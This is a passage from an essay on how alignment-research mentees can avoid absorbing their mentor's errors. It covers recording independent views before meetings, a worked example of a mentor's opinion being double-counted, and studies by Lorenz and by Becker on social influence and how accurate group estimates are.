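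More contact between streams could correct errors or spread them. A fellow who hears a good objection over dinner may abandon a bad assumption. But one stream's early failure may also persuade everyone in the house to drop a promising technique, as Zollman's model predicts for a group that shares everything. Streams could avoid this by letting at least one group continue with an idea the others have given up, while still discussing their arguments freely.

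### Writing an answer down first

The easiest protection against shared errors is for a mentee to record their own view before hearing the mentor's. Predicting what the mentor will say is a separate exercise, used to learn the mentor's taste. Before a meeting, a mentee might write "run the larger model next, because the effect may vanish" and keep the note even if the mentor prefers something else. After three months, the mentee can check which disagreements they were right about.

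Nanda keeps his own view separate from the one he holds after taking other people's into account. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* further divides a person's own view into what their model implies and what they believe after allowing for errors in that model. If a mentee reports only their final figure, the mentor's opinion can be counted twice. Suppose a mentee's own estimate of a risk is 30%, the mentor says 60%, and the mentee settles on 45%. Somebody who averages the 45% with the mentor's 60% gets 52.5%, and has unknowingly given the mentor's opinion three-quarters of the weight. If the mentee had also reported the 30%, averaging that with the mentor's 60% would have given 45%.

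Nobody seems to have tested this with alignment mentees, but psychologists and sociologists have run related experiments. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as crime figures, several times each. When students could see one another's answers, their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) later found that exchanging estimates can improve a group's accuracy when everyone has similar influence. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's answer, which helped only if that answer lay in the direction of the truth.

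A mentor is at the centre of a stream in much the same way. Fellows will usually become more accurate about whether a result is a bug by moving towards the mentor's answer, and their earlier notes will show how much they have learned. Nobody can say yet whether the mentor is moving them in the right direction on the probability of catastrophe, but a note written on the first day would at least record their original estimate.
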